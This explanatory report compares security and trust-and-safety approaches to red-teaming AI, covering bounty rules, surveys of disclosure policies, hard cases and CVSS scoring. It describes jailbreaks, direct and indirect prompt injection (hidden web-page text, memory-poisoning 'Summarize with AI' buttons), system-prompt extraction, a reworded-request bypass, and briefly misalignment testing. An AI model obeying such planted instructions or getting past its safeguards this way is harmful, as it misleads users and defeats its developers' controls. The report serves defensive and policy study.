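# Security testing and trust-and-safety testing of AI: how each defines a vulnerability, severity and success, and what each overlooks

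## Two professions that share the word red-teaming

Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word covers two kinds of work that developed separately. Security testers come from computer security and look for ways an attacker could break into a system or misuse it. Trust-and-safety testers come from content moderation, the enforcement of a platform's rules on what people may post. They look for harmful content, features that people can abuse, and harm to users. A tester of each kind may send the same message to the same chatbot, get the same reply, and disagree about whether they have found a problem.

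The US executive order on AI of October 2023 mentioned red-teaming eight times and defined it as a search for "flaws and vulnerabilities", including discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and the potential for misuse. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected that this definition left practical questions open, such as which flaws to look for, who should look for them and what should happen to the results. They compared six public exercises, most of them by AI companies, and found that goals, methods and reporting all varied.

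### From war games to bug bounties

Feffer and colleagues note that the US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for the side that played the Soviet Union in its simulations. A blue team played the United States. By the early 1970s US defence agencies were sending "tiger teams", small groups of specialists, to break into their own shared computers and report how they got in. In June 1997, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, a National Security Agency team played a hostile state and got into Defense Department networks with hacking tools that anyone could download.

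The commercial counterpart of these exercises is the penetration test, an authorised attack on a defined set of systems to find exploitable weaknesses. Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve people who do this work for a living for *Understanding Hackers' Work*. Most were in Central Europe, and they had nine years' experience on average. The interviewees described red-teaming as only one of several kinds of assignment, the longest and most secretive.

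| Assignment | Days of work | Testers | Hidden from the defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 30 or more | 3 or 4 | Always |
| Test of industrial control systems | 7 to 10 | 1 or 2 | Never |
| Internal network test | 7 to 10 | 1 or 2 | If the client wishes |
| Penetration test | 5 to 10 | 1 or 2 | If the client wishes |
| Vulnerability assessment | 2 to 4 | 1 | Not usually |

A vulnerability assessment covers many machines quickly, largely with automatic tools. A penetration test examines a single target in depth, often a copy of the system that the customer has set aside for testing. A red team gets a mission, such as reaching the company's source code, and may use any route within a broad scope, including deceiving the staff. It also tests whether the defenders notice, and it doesn't aim for broad coverage. By this standard, much of what AI companies call red-teaming (a few days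 of probing a known model, with its developer's full knowledge) would count as a penetration test at most.

Happe and Cito's interviewees who test web applications also said they spend most of their effort on authorisation, logging in as one user and trying to read another user's data. They are checking a security boundary, a separation between parties or privileges that a system is supposed to enforce.

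Companies also buy such findings one at a time through bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws covered by published rules. Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, opened one in 1995. Suppose a customer of an online shop changes one digit in a web address and sees a stranger's order. She reports it, and the shop confirms the flaw, repairs the page and pays her. Because the rules determine which reports earn money, a company that publishes them also shows what it regards as a flaw.

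### From content policies to chatbots

Trust and safety began with a different problem. People used platforms to cheat, harass or recruit, while the systems worked as their makers intended. Platforms responded with written policies, moderators who removed posts, and abuse teams that hunted for spam and fake accounts. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes a field that now includes policy writers, threat analysts and investigators. The researchers held workshops with 43 experts from the field in five areas: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism.

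For most of its history, trust and safety was reactive, with staff dealing with harm after a user flagged something or a legal request arrived. Automation sped this up. For terrorist material, platforms compare uploads with a shared database of digital fingerprints, which held more than 2.3 million entries in early 2024, according to Kelley and colleagues. Fingerprints catch only copies, but a chatbot composes new text at every request, so moderators have no earlier copy to match. The most direct way to learn what the chatbot will write is to provoke it before release. Kelley and colleagues see the whole field moving in this direction, towards building safety into a product's design, and note that many of its jobs now resemble those in "responsible AI" departments.

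People began systematically provoking chatbots in 2022. That year the AI company Anthropic published 38,961 attacks that paid crowdworkers had written against its models. The crowdworkers were looking for objectionable content, as moderators do, though they were neither moderators nor hackers. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few AI researchers without a military or security background knew the term red-teaming when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Within a year, DEF CON, a long-running hacker conference, was hosting a public exercise in which visitors tried to make language models misbehave.

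The term "red-teaming" changed meaning as it moved from security to AI. *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that in the security sense, people with offensive hacking skills try to gain unauthorised access to a specific target. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* finds that typing hostile prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to traditional cyber red-teaming, and that the narrower, prompt-based meaning leans towards safety and away from security. That meaning also leaves out every AI system that does not take language as input.

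Like content moderators, people who red-team chatbots can be harmed psychologically by the disturbing material they see. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) cites research on moderators' psychological well-being, and Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) recommends that employers let testers step away from disturbing output when they need to. By contrast, the penetration testers in Happe and Cito's study complained of poor documentation and finicky tools.

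### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and system cards

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce output its rules forbid. For example, a developer might tell a homework assistant never to give finished answers, but a pupil gets them by asking it to play an absent-minded teacher who reads the answer key aloud.

Prompt injection exploits the way applications talk to models. An application typically sends the model a single stream of text, in which the developer's instructions sit beside whatever the user or some outside source has supplied, and the model may obey the wrong part. In the direct kind the user types the rogue instruction. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025), in *Summon a demon and bind it*, describe a contest called HackAPrompt, with ten levels of differing filters and prompt templates, in which the goal was almost always to make the model print "I have been PWNED", hacker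 slang for having lost. (They count the winning entries as jailbreaks. Usage is loose.)

In the indirect kind, a third party hides the instruction in material that the model will read. For example, a pancake recipe on the web might include an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading the page to finish with a joke about giraffes. Someone who asked an assistant to summarise the recipe would then get the joke as well. Here the user is the victim, whereas the pupil with the homework assistant was the attacker.

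A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. In its March 2023 card for GPT-4, OpenAI said it had given early access to outside experts in fields from cybersecurity to international security, and it printed some of the prompts they had tried. System cards are one of the few places where an outsider can see the work of both professions.

### Two literatures that hardly meet

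The clearest sign of a split comes from *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which compares 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on cyber red teams. The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, sorted the papers by the stages of an engagement that each one reported.

A full security engagement starts with pre-engagement, when the team and the system's owner agree on scope, rules and aims. Scanning then maps what could be attacked, vulnerability analysis picks out the weaknesses worth trying, and exploitation is the attempt to use them. The 69 cyber papers covered these stages fairly well, but none reported exploiting an AI component. All 99 AI papers did, though none of them reported pre-engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software.

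Sinha and colleagues use these figures to argue for merging the two kinds of team. Every AI paper attacks an AI component, but this is almost true by definition, since a paper that did not would hardly count as AI red-teaming. The finding that no cyber paper does so is more informative, although many of the networks in those papers may have had no AI to exploit. Papers also include only what their authors thought worth publishing, so a team that spent a week agreeing on rules with a client might leave that out of an article about a new attack.

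The comparison is based on people who publish, and its "AI red teams" are mostly academics, not the trust-and-safety testers this report covers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) identified 107 public datasets and code repositories for red-teaming large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. Universities produced 39 alone and 34 with companies, while companies alone produced 19 and open-source groups 15. Someone who tests a chatbot against a company's self-harm policy and files the result in an internal tracker is missing from both sides of the comparison. The comparison therefore shows a wide gap between security research and machine-learning research, but it is weaker evidence about the two professions inside companies.

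### How testers describe the work

Interviews get closer to practice, and the earliest set found no settled profession. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT appeared, choosing those most active in online discussions of how to make models misbehave. Their job titles included penetration tester, artist, game designer, research scientist and "inventory at a weed farm". Asked what they called the activity, six said prompt engineering, four said red teaming, four said prompt injection and two said jailbreaking. The researchers later settled on "LLM red teaming", partly because the interviewees so often spoke of the model as a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass.

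Curiosity and fun motivated most of these people, while fewer were motivated by worry about harm. One of them called the manual work AI red teaming and added that it is "different in spirit from cybersecurity red teaming". Formal teams for this work barely existed at the time, so the study mostly describes the people and practices from which a profession could form.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues later interviewed a more uniform group of 22 people, all with a background in computer science and fifteen of them doctoral students. Twenty thought of red-teaming as a search through the enormous space of possible prompts for those that make a model fail. They judged their work by how much of that space they had covered and by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. The other two, who came from language processing, thought of it as detecting bad content,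 a task scored by agreement with labels assigned beforehand. The detection view is recognisably a moderator's, but the search view is not quite a penetration tester's because it includes no owner, boundary or particular attacker. However, the researchers had excluded datasets about security exploits when they recruited, and only three of the 22 worked in industry, so the sample could not fully represent the security culture.

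The two professions appear side by side in *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025), which draws on interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI or work closely with those who do. Two worked for outsourcing firms that test other companies' systems, and they talked like security testers. One described the job as "simulating adversarial hackers to discover the problems in networks or systems". Staff at technology companies spoke more about evaluating how a system and its users respond. One tester worked at a social media company where a model writes comments under users' posts. Each of the four people on the team oversaw a list of keywords, and the tester said their discussions never went beyond the lists. An outside expert in risk management compared the work to that of "the content moderators on the internet", but done in advance.

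This is the best direct evidence that the two views of the job coexist under one name, but it is thin. The evidence for the security view comes from two people, more than half of the sample had under a year's experience, and Ren and colleagues excluded candidates whose testing did not concern harm to users. They attribute the differences to how employers shape the work, which is not quite the same as attributing them to the testers' training.

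Another possibility is that testers, whoever they are, find what their instructions point them to. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. For an experiment, they rewrote the instructions from each of five real exercises for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. A language model acting as the attacker wrote 100 prompts under each version, and the researchers ran every prompt against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. The attacker, the method of attack and the judge stayed the same throughout.

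The instructions alone affected how often attacks succeeded. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both produced more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Success rates tended to be higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm in detail. If human testers respond in the same way, someone working from a detailed content policy may look less effective than an equally skilled colleague working from a few vivid examples. Whether they do is uncertain, because the attackers here were all machines and the harms were all of the trust-and-safety kind.

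Still, the result makes it hard to attribute every difference between the professions to temperament or skill. A penetration tester works to a scope agreed with a client, and a trust-and-safety tester works to a policy. If they swapped documents, some of the contrast might disappear, but probably not all of it, because someone who has never attacked a network will not learn to do it from a page of instructions. People also still have to write the instructions when testing is automated. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, a third piece from Georgetown's CSET, points out that tools which send prompts automatically cannot help their users decide what kinds of failure to test for.

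### Mixed teams, and a third group

Many people fit neither description neatly. Some teams, including Microsoft's, do both jobs. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) reports that companies increasingly assign red-teaming to policy analysts, product managers and subject experts as well as AI researchers, and that many of these people have never learned the vocabulary of attacks. Ren and colleagues also interviewed testers whose work combined attack and defence. One would gather information on threats in the morning, simulate attacks, and then write up the repairs for other departments, a task that belongs to the blue team in a traditional exercise.

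A third group has emerged that asks different questions from the other two. Some of its members test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. They want to measure what the model can do, so they may not need a jailbreak. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that developers sometimes give these experts a version of the model without its safety guardrails. The experts tend to come from the field being tested. Anthropic used national security specialists to test one of its early models and did not publish the details of their findings.

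Others in this group test for misalignment, in which a model acts on its own in ways its developers did not intend. Sinha and colleagues, who want most AI testing to be treated as part of cybersecurity, concede that this differs substantially from the threat models security testers know. A threat model describes who might attack, what they want, what they can do and what they would damage, and in this case the attacker is the software itself. They suggest that the closest equivalent in security is the insider threat, an employee who already has access. Trust and safety has no such precedent, because its rules and staff have always dealt with the conduct of people.

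## What counts as a vulnerability

Red Hat, a software company that also provides AI models, defines a security vulnerability as a weakness in an AI system that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something, integrity means that only authorized people can change it, and availability means that the system works when its users need it.

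In practice, the harm comes from crossing a security boundary. The shop customer who changed a digit and saw a stranger's order crossed the boundary between two accounts. If she had reached her own order the same way, the page might still be badly built, but she would have seen only what she was entitled to see. An attacker must also be able to use the weakness. Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every report under the bounty rules it posted in May 2026 on HackerOne, a platform that hosts such programmes.

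The definition does not specify the attacker's method. In an SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form and a poorly secured site runs them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe the view that a leak of sensitive data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. People who hold this view see no need for a special category of AI vulnerability.

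Whether something counts as a vulnerability depends largely on where the security boundary lies. Anthropic's rules for its programming agent, Claude Code, are an example. The agent can ask the user's permission before it runs a command, and Anthropic treats a way around that request as a vulnerability. The user can also switch on a mode in which the agent edits any file in the working folder without asking, and other software on the machine may then execute an edited file. Anthropic holds the user responsible for that and does not call it a vulnerability. The damage to the machine might be the same in both cases, but the user gave up the boundary in the second by letting the agent edit files without permission requests.

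### Harm without a break-in

Trust-and-safety testers look for outputs or uses that break a content policy or harm someone, even if nobody has crossed a security boundary. If a customer logged in to his own account receives a recruitment speech for a violent group from a model running as its developer built it, that counts as a finding. Red Hat puts such cases under "AI safety", by which it means unexpected behaviour that falls outside the model's documented purpose but leaves confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. It links them with harmful content and does not classify them as security vulnerabilities.

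This notion depends on a written policy, and often on who is asking. Anthropic has published a list of requests to Claude Fable 5 that its classifiers (separate AI systems that screen a model's traffic) should block. It classes penetration testing and exploit writing as "high-risk dual use", because security professionals and criminals both do them routinely. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. It expects to block these requests until it has better ways to give access only to legitimate users. The same code can therefore be a violation or legitimate work, depending on who requests it, and a change of policy can create or remove a finding even if the model stays the same.

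People can disagree about whether a jailbreak has taken place. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to Fable 5 days after its launch over an alleged jailbreak, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the White House's report at Anthropic's request. In an account from The Atlantic reproduced by Willison (2026), she said the testers had given Fable deliberately insecure code. It refused to review the code for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code, and the testers then did some further steps by hand. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended". If the rules allow the model to fix code, then rewording a request to ask for a fix doesn't bypass them. Anthropic publicly lists fixing simple or already identified flaws as a benign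 use, but it also says it wants to stop Fable from finding flaws that other available models can't.

### Google's middle category

An abuse risk, as Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* use the term, falls between the two notions. It is a product feature that can cause unexpected damage to a user or platform when someone uses it in an unexpected way. In one of Google's examples, a social app lets people look up which of their contacts have joined. The feature is legitimate, but if the app doesn't limit lookups, a spammer can submit millions of phone numbers and build a database of users.

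Google contrasts abuse risks with security vulnerabilities, which are loopholes that need a fix. It argues that abuse risks are often inherent to features. Removing the number lookup would remove the feature, so the app's makers have to keep it and make it hard to exploit at scale, for instance with a quota. They accept that a spammer can still look up a few numbers.

Google also distinguishes a technique from an instance. It will pay for a method of flooding Google Maps with fake reviews that its abuse systems don't detect. It pays nothing for a report that one particular restaurant probably has fake reviews, although a moderator would have to deal with it. Abuse risk therefore covers harms close to those in trust and safety, but a report needs evidence closer to what security requires, namely an attack scenario and a design or implementation problem that could lead to significant harm.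 Security engineers sort the reports, which Google warns may take longer than usual because its staff have to work out an abuser's motives and how a real attack would unfold.

Google excludes jailbreaks from the Abuse programme, along with any harm that people could already do with other tools, so the category of abuse risk is narrower in practice than its definition. A jailbreak seems to fit that definition because a fraudster uses the chatbot's main feature, writing fluent, persuasive text, in a way its makers did not intend, and the remedy is a better guardrail.

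### The rules side by side

In October 2023 Google first added AI clauses to the Abuse programme, sorted by technique (Google, 2023). Stealing a model counted only if the model was confidential and the attacker obtained its exact design or weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Tricking a model into a wrong classification counted if it defeated a security control. On 6 October 2025 Google moved these matters into a separate AI programme (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). Two Google security managers admitted that the scope had not always been clear and that researchers were confused about AI abuse issues, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

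OpenAI has two bounty programmes. Its security bounty covers access to data, features or functions beyond a user's permissions. In March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026). The two teams may pass reports to each other. Red Hat's page sets out no bounty, so its entry in the table is a classification.

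| Rules | What counts | What does not | Where else to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Abuse programme (AI clauses, 2023) | Hidden prompt injections that change a victim's account; leaks of sensitive training data or prompts; theft of confidential models | Jailbreaks and false answers in one's own session; copyright complaints; harm already possible with other tools | A channel for content issues |
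| Google, AI programme (October 2025) | Changes to a victim's account or data; sensitive leaks; theft of model parameters; lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment; persistent denial of service | Jailbreaks, alignment issues and other content problems | Feedback buttons inside the product |
| OpenAI, security bounty | Access beyond a user's permissions | Problems with what the model writes | The safety bounty, if the report fits its terms |
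| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents; harmful actions by agents; leaks of proprietary information; evasion of bans and anti-automation controls | Jailbreaks; breaches of content policy without demonstrable impact | Occasional private campaigns |
| Anthropic, HackerOne policy (May 2026) | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | A separate email address |
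| Red Hat, AI classification | Exploitable weaknesses that harm confidentiality, integrity or availability | Harmful content and other "AI safety" issues | None given |

SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the AI programme also excludes prompt injections, which seems to contradict the clause on changes to a victim's account. Google probably now judges reports by their effect, so a prompt injection by itself earns no bounty, but one that deletes a victim's calendar would qualify as an unauthorised change to the victim's data.

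Despite its name, OpenAI's safety programme covers little content moderation. It covers the hijacking of agents, which are models that take actions through tools, such as browsing or sending mail. An outsider who hijacks an agent to extract its user's private information has crossed a boundary in the ordinary security sense. The programme also covers dodging a ban, which is abuse in Google's sense. Content qualifies only through an exception that lets OpenAI reward other flaws, case by case, if they offer a direct path to user harm and OpenAI could take specific steps to fix them.

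A company may exclude something from its bug bounty and still consider it a vulnerability. Anthropic does not pay for denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, although availability is one of the three properties in the standard definition and Red Hat counts such attacks. It also excludes physical break-ins, compromised insiders and phishing, all of which a red team might use. A company may not want strangers to try these things on its staff and servers. A bounty's scope therefore shows what a company wants the public to look for, but is weaker evidence of what the company's own testers regard as a flaw.

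These rules also change often. OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026, but *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes changes to the payments, not to the scope. Anthropic closed an older disclosure programme on the day it posted the May 2026 policy and directed all reports to the bounty. It later opened a separate HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. That programme pays nothing, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, but anyone may submit to it without signing a confidentiality agreement.

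### Why the companies exclude jailbreaks

According to Piao and colleagues, Google told researchers that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is sound in security terms, since a person who tricks a chatbot on his own account has not attacked anyone else's. But the chatbot's output can harm people outside the session, such as the recipient of a fraudulent letter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and design explosives. The own-session argument is enough to dismiss a jailbreak that produces a rude poem, but it doesn't address the risk to other people when a jailbreak helps someone build a bomb.

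Google and OpenAI also argue that they cannot repair jailbreaks the way they repair code. Google wrote that a full remedy might be infeasible, and OpenAI wrote that problems with models are not standalone flaws it can fix directly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both have a stake in the question, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.

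They also report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a safeguard across a whole set of forbidden questions. This finding supports both sides, because the weaknesses are real and worth reporting, but a company that fixes them one at a time may never finish. Ordinary software is in a similar position, and companies don't reject a report of one bug because others remain. The better argument for treating models differently is that a patch usually removes a known bug, while retraining a model or adjusting a filter may only make a jailbreak work less often.

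Some AI companies pay bounties for jailbreaks, which undercuts the claim that jailbreaks don't suit bounties at all. OpenAI runs an ongoing private programme that pays for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar invitation-only scheme. Security bodies have moved in this direction too. CERT/CC, which has passed reports from finders to software makers since 1988, published a formal vulnerability note in April 2025, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have said that such bounties could be useful in the way that disclosure is for ordinary software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

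A more practical disagreement is over how people should report bad content. Kotsovinos and Flynn, both vice-presidents at Google, want them to use the feedback buttons in the product, because the buttons capture the model version and the user's context, which safety teams need to diagnose the problem. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, they could mark a reply as offensive or unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and found nowhere to describe the method behind it. The buttons therefore work well for reporting individual instances but poorly for reporting techniques. Under the Google Maps rule, by contrast, Google pays for reports of techniques and ignores individual instances.

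Email does not always work either. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may play a part, since a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence. An understaffed inbox would explain the silence equally well.

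The companies' strongest argument for excluding jailbreaks is that most of them don't matter. OpenAI's examples are a model that uses rude language or repeats what any search engine would find. If every such jailbreak earned a reward, staff would spend most of their time reading reports of them. This justifies a threshold of harm, but a general exclusion also rejects the few jailbreaks that would meet that threshold.

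### What 264 companies accept

A few famous companies may not be typical. In the broadest survey, Piao and colleagues selected 264 companies from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market-research firm. They looked for disclosure policies in the standard file that websites use for security contacts, on three bounty platforms and through web searches. They found documents for 168 companies. The other 96 (36%) had no channel for reporting a flaw. Of all 264 companies, about 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies gave little more than a contact address.

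The researchers then searched the documents for terms related to AI. Only 48 companies, 18% of the total, mentioned AI vulnerabilities, though the share was 48% among companies that provide models. The researchers extracted 422 passages from those 48 companies' policies. Two researchers independently coded a sample of 100 passages and largely agreed. The team also traced 205 changes in how the policies treated AI between 2018 and August 2025.

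The policies contained 140 statements that put a type of AI vulnerability in or out of scope. The shares in the last column are calculated from the counts.

| Type | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Authentication | 2 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| System integrity | 5 | 1 | 83% |
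| Supply chain | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Policy violations | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Resource consumption | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Other | 3 | 4 | 43% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

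Model extraction means copying a model or its inner workings. Data poisoning means planting bad material in a model's training data, and an inference attack reveals what that data contained. An adversarial example is an input altered to make the model err.

The paper's percentages do not always match its counts. It gives harmful output as 45% in one place and 42% in another, but only 45% fits ten acceptances out of 22. For hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact), it gives both 17% and 14%. One acceptance in seven is 14%, while 17% is one in six. The counts are also so small that if two more companies had accepted jailbreaks, the share would have risen from 27% to 38%.

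Companies accept nearly all problems that they define by the security goal violated (29 of 32 statements). They are less consistent about problems defined by an attack technique, and they split evenly, 25 to 25, over problems with what a model writes or discloses. The most common reasons for exclusion are that the report shows too little impact (eight companies) and that the model is behaving as expected (seven). Five companies say such problems are hard to reproduce, four accept the risk as low, and only two say they cannot patch them.

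Most companies had taken no position. Piao and colleagues class 115 of the 264 as silent because their policies did not address AI vulnerabilities. Another 103 were restrictive, but 96 of these had no reporting channel, and only seven refused AI reports. The remaining 46 told researchers what to do with an AI flaw, and eight of those, including OpenAI, offered a separate, unpaid channel. A company with a silent policy may still fix an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no AI clause in its policy but patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code on a user's machine.

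To see whether the policies match what goes wrong, the researchers took 1,130 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and linked 320 of them to companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of these incidents and misinformation another 15%, for a total of 41%, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. Elsewhere the paper gives 47% for toxic and false content alone, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 41% that also includes discrimination. Google appeared most often in the discrimination cases, and OpenAI in those about misinformation, which OpenAI's policy put strictly out of scope.

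The 41% is a share of incidents and the 5% is a share of companies, so the two are not directly comparable. More than a third of those companies had no policy in which to accept anything. Among the policies that mention harmful output, nearly half of the statements accept it. The database also relies on news reports and public submissions, which are more likely to cover a chatbot's racist remark than a security hole that a company quietly repaired. Piao and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They do not argue that bounties should cover content, but they recommend that companies at least track such problems through dedicated reporting channels.

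The surveyed policies also date from August 2025 at the latest. The survey therefore predates Google's AI programme, OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's current rules, although none of these brings ordinary jailbreaks into scope.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a man jailbreaks a chatbot in his own session and gets it to write a fake appeal for flood victims, with his own bank details at the bottom. A trust-and-safety tester would record a failure as soon as the text appeared. A security tester would check whether he had reached anyone else's data or changed anyone else's account, and he had not. The security tester might add that the man could have written the appeal himself. All five bounty programs in the table would reject the report, although OpenAI's might accept it if the company saw a direct path to harm and a specific fix.

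Suppose a woman asks her assistant to summarise a web page where the man has hidden an instruction, and the summary ends with the same appeal, including his bank details. A security tester can call this a loss of integrity, because an outsider has altered her assistant's output. A trust-and-safety tester sees the same forbidden text, now shown to someone who never asked for it and may trust it. Both count it as a flaw, but the man might not be paid for reporting it, because a paragraph the woman can ignore may not meet the companies' conditions. OpenAI requires that a hijacked agent take a harmful action or leak sensitive information, and Google's 2023 clauses required a change to the victim's account or a decision that directly affected the victim.

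Hidden instructions can also produce text that breaks no content policy. Microsoft found companies hiding commands in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. When a user clicks the button, the command instructs their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. A moderator reading the resulting recommendation would see an ordinary sentence about a product, while someone checking security boundaries would notice that an outsider had written to the assistant's memory. Google's 2025 clause on lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment appears to cover this case. The security definition therefore sometimes catches harm to a user's judgement that a content policy misses.

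System prompt extraction is harder to classify. A system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer places before the user's input, and users often coax models into reciting it. Doing so breaches confidentiality only if the prompt was confidential. Under Google's clauses, such a report qualified when the prompt contained sensitive information. Anthropic says that revealing Claude's prompt is not a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes these prompts itself. Microsoft turned down four reports about its Copilot assistant from the engineer John Russell, including one about a leaked system prompt, according to TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection security flaws or AI limitations*. If a prompt contains a password, both Google and a security tester would count the leak as a vulnerability, but the developer made the more basic mistake by putting the password there. Extraction matters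 little to a trust-and-safety tester, since the instructions are seldom harmful to read.

In the last example, a traveller asks an airline's chatbot whether she needs a visa, and it wrongly says she doesn't. She is turned back at the border. There was no attacker and nobody crossed a boundary, so this isn't a vulnerability under the security definition. The trust-and-safety definition covers it because she came to harm, but a tester who works strictly from a content policy could miss it, since the answer is polite, on topic and free of forbidden material. Google and Anthropic both put such answers out of scope. Piao and colleagues report that Amazon regards them as a question of responsible use with no clear effect on security. The travel company Priceline is a partial exception. Its policy covers misleading responses, and it reviews AI reports case by case and pays if someone could exploit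 the problem in a meaningful way.

A wrong answer can be classified differently if someone planted the error. Red Hat counts it as a vulnerability when an attacker can corrupt a model through further training so that it gives out wrong information. If that had happened here, the answer the traveller received would be the result of a security flaw under Red Hat's definition, even though its wording would be the same. Google's clauses on tampering with training data were stricter, and applied only where the model's output changed a victim's account or data.

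## How severity is ranked

Companies rank confirmed flaws by severity because engineers can't fix them all at once. Security teams usually start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a software flaw from 0 to 10. It belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports teams responding to computer break-ins. Trust-and-safety teams have no shared score. They weigh how serious the harm is, how vulnerable the affected person is, how often the model causes the harm and how many people are exposed to it.

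### The CVSS formula

CVSS has several layers, but companies typically publish only the base score, which describes the flaw itself and leaves out any one customer's circumstances. In version 3.1, released in 2019, an analyst computes the base score from eight answers, all of which have fixed weights except the one on scope.

| Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector: how close must the attacker be? | Anywhere on a network 0.85; neighbouring network 0.62; on the machine 0.55; physical contact 0.2 |
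| Attack complexity: does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges required: what access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
| User interaction: must a victim do something? | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |
| Scope: does the damage reach something under a different authority? | Unchanged or changed |
| Loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability (three answers) | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |

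If the scope changes, low and high privileges weigh 0.68 and 0.5 instead. Scope, the closest thing in the formula to a security boundary, changes when a flaw in one component lets an attacker damage another component that has its own rules of access.

The analyst first works out how easy the attack is:

exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

The easiest possible attack scores 3.9 here. It works over a network, at will, with no account and no help from the victim. The next step combines the three kinds of loss:

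loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)

Because of the multiplication, each further loss adds less than the one before. A total loss of confidentiality alone gives 0.56, while a total loss of all three gives 0.91. One of two equations then turns the loss into an impact:

impact (scope unchanged) = 6.42 × loss

impact (scope changed) = 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)¹⁵

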